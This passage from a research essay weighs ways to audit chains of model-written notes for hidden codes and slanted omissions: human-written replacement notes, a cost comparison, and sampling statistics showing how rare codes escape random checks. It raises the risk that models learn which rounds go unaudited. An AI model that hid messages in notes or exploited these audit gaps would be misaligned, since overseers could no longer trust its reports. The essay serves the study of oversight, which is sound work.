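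| Reader | Original note | Human-written note | Gain from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next model in the chain | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| A trusted model from another family | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

The trusted model gains only 3 points from the original note, so the human-written note seems to have kept most of what any reader could use. The next model gains 12 points, and the 9-point difference is an estimate of the gap, with the human-written note as the baseline. If both models had gained 12 points, it would be more likely that the person had left out something useful.

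A person who writes a replacement note from the original will change its wording but keep its claims. Working from the record of the round instead lets them also choose which facts to include, which could reveal a slant in the original. But two honest people may choose different facts, so the auditor should have several people write replacements and see how much the results vary.

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Farquhar and colleagues gave the loan summaries to an untrained copy of the reader, and Anwar and colleagues compared several sentinels. Anwar and colleagues also describe a related method, tandem training, in which West and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model write parts of a stronger model's reasoning during training, so the stronger model had to reason in a way the weaker one could continue. This reduced the stronger model's performance, but it still did better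 than the weaker model.

Tests of paraphrasing also replace the text, as in the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original and paraphrased reasoning. No published study appears to have replaced a model's notes with human-written ones, or had people continue from the model's notes to look for hidden content. People did take over from each other in Ought's relay, but they worked from notes written by other people.

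A person can't be expected to match a model's speed or knowledge, so people are best suited to short tasks. For example, the auditor could give a person the note and ask only which lead to follow next. If the next model keeps choosing leads that people given the same note would not, the auditor can investigate those choices.

### What it costs to audit every round

Suppose an auditor needs ten minutes to check a 300-word note against the record of the work. Checking a chain of 50 rounds would take a little over eight hours, which is reasonable for one important project. Checking 1,000 such chains would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and training runs can easily produce more notes than that.

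Tests of effect use less human time than reading but many more runs. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the 9-point gap in the invented example would require about 900 runs for each combination of reader and note, or 3,600 in total. Using the same tasks for every combination would reduce that number somewhat. If each run lasts a day, the test is practical only on a shortened version of the work.

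Anwar and colleagues suggest screening texts with statistical methods that take little compute, then measuring the gap for those that seem to merit a closer look. Developers could add matched pairs for facts that should never affect a note, such as an applicant's nationality. They should not use the screening to exempt notes entirely from human reading, since a slanted summary can look statistically ordinary.

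Random sampling reduces the amount of human reading but can easily miss rare messages. If one note in 100 contains a code and a reader always recognises it, a random sample of 100 notes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Reducing that risk to 5 per cent takes about 300 notes, or about 1,500 if readers recognise the code only one time in five. Reading more notes doesn't help if readers can't recognise the code at all, as in Yan and Murawaki's test.

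Sampling also works better for finding habits than single events. If a writer adopts an odd phrase in round 12 and later writers keep it, an auditor who reads five of the 50 notes at random will almost certainly see it. If the round 12 note instead leaves out an inconvenient fact, the auditor has only a 10 per cent chance of reading that note, and later notes will look complete because their writers never knew the fact.

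Auditing some chains from beginning to end is therefore probably better than reading the same number of notes scattered across many chains. The auditor can then compare each note with the one before it and see what disappeared. Notes that lead to an important decision, or that follow an update to the writer, deserve extra attention. The rest of the sample should stay random, so that a model can't learn which rounds won't be audited.

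Developers should also save the notes, model versions and work records from every round. An auditor who discovers a code in round 40 could then search the earlier notes for it, rerun the writers with matched pairs and find out when it began.
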